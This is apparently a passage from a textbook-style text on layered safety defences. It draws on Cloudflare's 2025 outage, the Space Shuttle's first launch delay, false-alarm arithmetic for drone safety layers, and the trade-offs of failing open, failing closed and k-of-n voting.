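Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model needs a list of features, the request traits it takes into account. Cloudflare updates this list every few minutes.

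Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November to a change meant to improve the security and reliability of a database:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced the feature list.
2. The query that built the list did not specify which part of the database to search. With the new permissions, it found a second set of entries and added duplicates to the list.
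3. The list grew to more than 200 features, compared with about 60 in normal use. The traffic software had a limit of 200, intended to stop it from using too much memory, and treated a longer list as an error that it had no code to handle.
4. Cloudflare's system quickly copied the list to every machine in the network. The traffic software failed, and from 11:28 visitors to customers' websites received error pages.

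At first the database sometimes produced a good list and sometimes a bad one, depending on which machine ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. Debugging tools also slowed the network by using a lot of processing power to record the errors. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers had restored an old list by hand, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

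CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had good reason to send updates everywhere quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly. A staged release leaves some customers without the newest protection for longer, but a short delay is enough to catch a file that crashes every machine within minutes.

Cloudflare completed a programme of repairs in May 2026, according to its *Code Orange* (2026). The software now keeps using the old list if it receives one it cannot read. Cloudflare expects that the same mistake would today affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it. The company is also dividing its network so that separate copies of a service handle different groups of customers.

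### False alarms accumulate

Even layers that work as intended sometimes stop a safe action. If any layer can stop the system, each new one adds false alarms. Suppose the drone has three independent layers, and each wrongly stops 2% of safe flights. The share of safe flights that at least one layer stops is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

Diversity makes this worse. Three layers that raised false alarms on exactly the same flights would stop only 2% of them, but such similar layers might also miss the same dangers. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring two layers to agree before the drone lands, at the price of more misses. The table assumes independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous flights:

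| Rule for stopping | Safe flights stopped | Dangerous flights missed |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, used alone | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three layers | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three layers | 0.12% | 2.8% |

Most alarms will be false if danger is rare. Suppose ten out of 10,000 flights head out of the permitted area and the layers catch them all. With one layer, the operator sees about 200 false alarms and ten real ones, so one alarm in 21 is real. With three layers, any of which can stop a flight, only one alarm in 60 is real.

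People who find that nearly every alarm is false tend to respond more slowly, assume the next one is false too, or switch the alarm off. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers are the most likely to defeat a safeguard that stops them from working, for example by propping open a locked door. He doubts training will solve this, because the problem also occurs among well-trained people.

A false alarm takes up time even when the operator responds perfectly, because someone has to review every safe request that a gate like Xia's rejects. If the reviewers have too little time, they may begin to approve requests without checking them.

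### The Space Shuttle's first launch attempt

Separate channels have to work together, and the connection between them can fail even when both channels work. The Space Shuttle had four primary computers that ran the same software, and a fifth that ran another company's software in case the primary software contained a mistake. The backup had to follow the primary computers' data exchanges at precisely the right times to be ready to take over.

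NASA postponed the Shuttle's first flight by two days on 10 April 1981 because the backup computer could not synchronise with the primary computers. A timing error in the primary software had put some of its work one cycle out of step with the rest. The error had about a one-in-67 chance of appearing when engineers started the computers, and restarting them cleared it.

Without a backup to synchronise, the flight could probably have gone ahead on time, but the crew would have had no protection against a mistake common to all four primary computers. That protection was well worth a two-day delay. The same kind of fault is more dangerous in a moving vehicle, where two safety systems may send conflicting commands. That risk was one reason the Volvo's own emergency braking was off in the Tempe crash.

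### Failing closed and failing open

A defence *fails closed* if activity stops when the defence stops working, and *fails open* if activity continues without it. During Cloudflare's outage, the company's login service failed closed, so people who could not log in could not reach the applications behind it. Its email service failed open and kept delivering messages after losing one source of information about spam.

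The same setting can have different effects on different websites. During a Cloudflare outage, an older version of the company's traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while websites that did not use the score were unaffected.

For accidents, the choice between failing open and failing closed depends on whether an unguarded period would do more harm than stopping. Cloudflare's software now fails open if it can't read a new configuration and has no old one, because the company considers unfiltered traffic much better than downtime. This is reasonable for a bot filter, but a login service that failed open would let anyone in.

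If a filter fails open, an attacker who can crash it can then send whatever it would have blocked. If it fails closed, customers may remove the defence themselves. A site that bypasses Cloudflare to get back online, for example, loses Cloudflare's filtering. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers, including who had approved emergency changes to traffic routing and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

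If a defence fails closed, an attacker can deny service by deliberately triggering it. If an account locks after ten wrong passwords, anyone can lock out its owner. Similarly, if a drone lands whenever its position sources disagree, a person with a cheap jammer could ground every such drone that flies past.

Voting can make this harder, but only by making another attack easier. Suppose the drone lands when at least k of its n layers report danger, and the attacker can make any layer they control report whatever they like. The attacker then needs to control

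- k layers to force a landing when the drone is safe;
- n − k + 1 layers to prevent a landing when it is in danger.

With n layers, the number an attacker must control to ground a drone and the number they must control to hide a danger always add up to n + 1. If a drone with three layers lands on any one report, an attacker can ground it by controlling one layer but must control all three to hide a danger. If the drone needs two reports to land, either attack requires control of two layers. Raising one number without lowering the other requires another layer that the attacker cannot control along with the rest.

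A less drastic fallback reduces what the attacker gains. A login system can impose a longer delay after each wrong password instead of locking the account, although this still inconveniences the owner. The drone could fly to a nearby landing site if it still has a position source that the jammer does not affect, and land on the spot only if it has none. The operator would lose a delivery but could recover the drone, which would be less likely to come down on a road.
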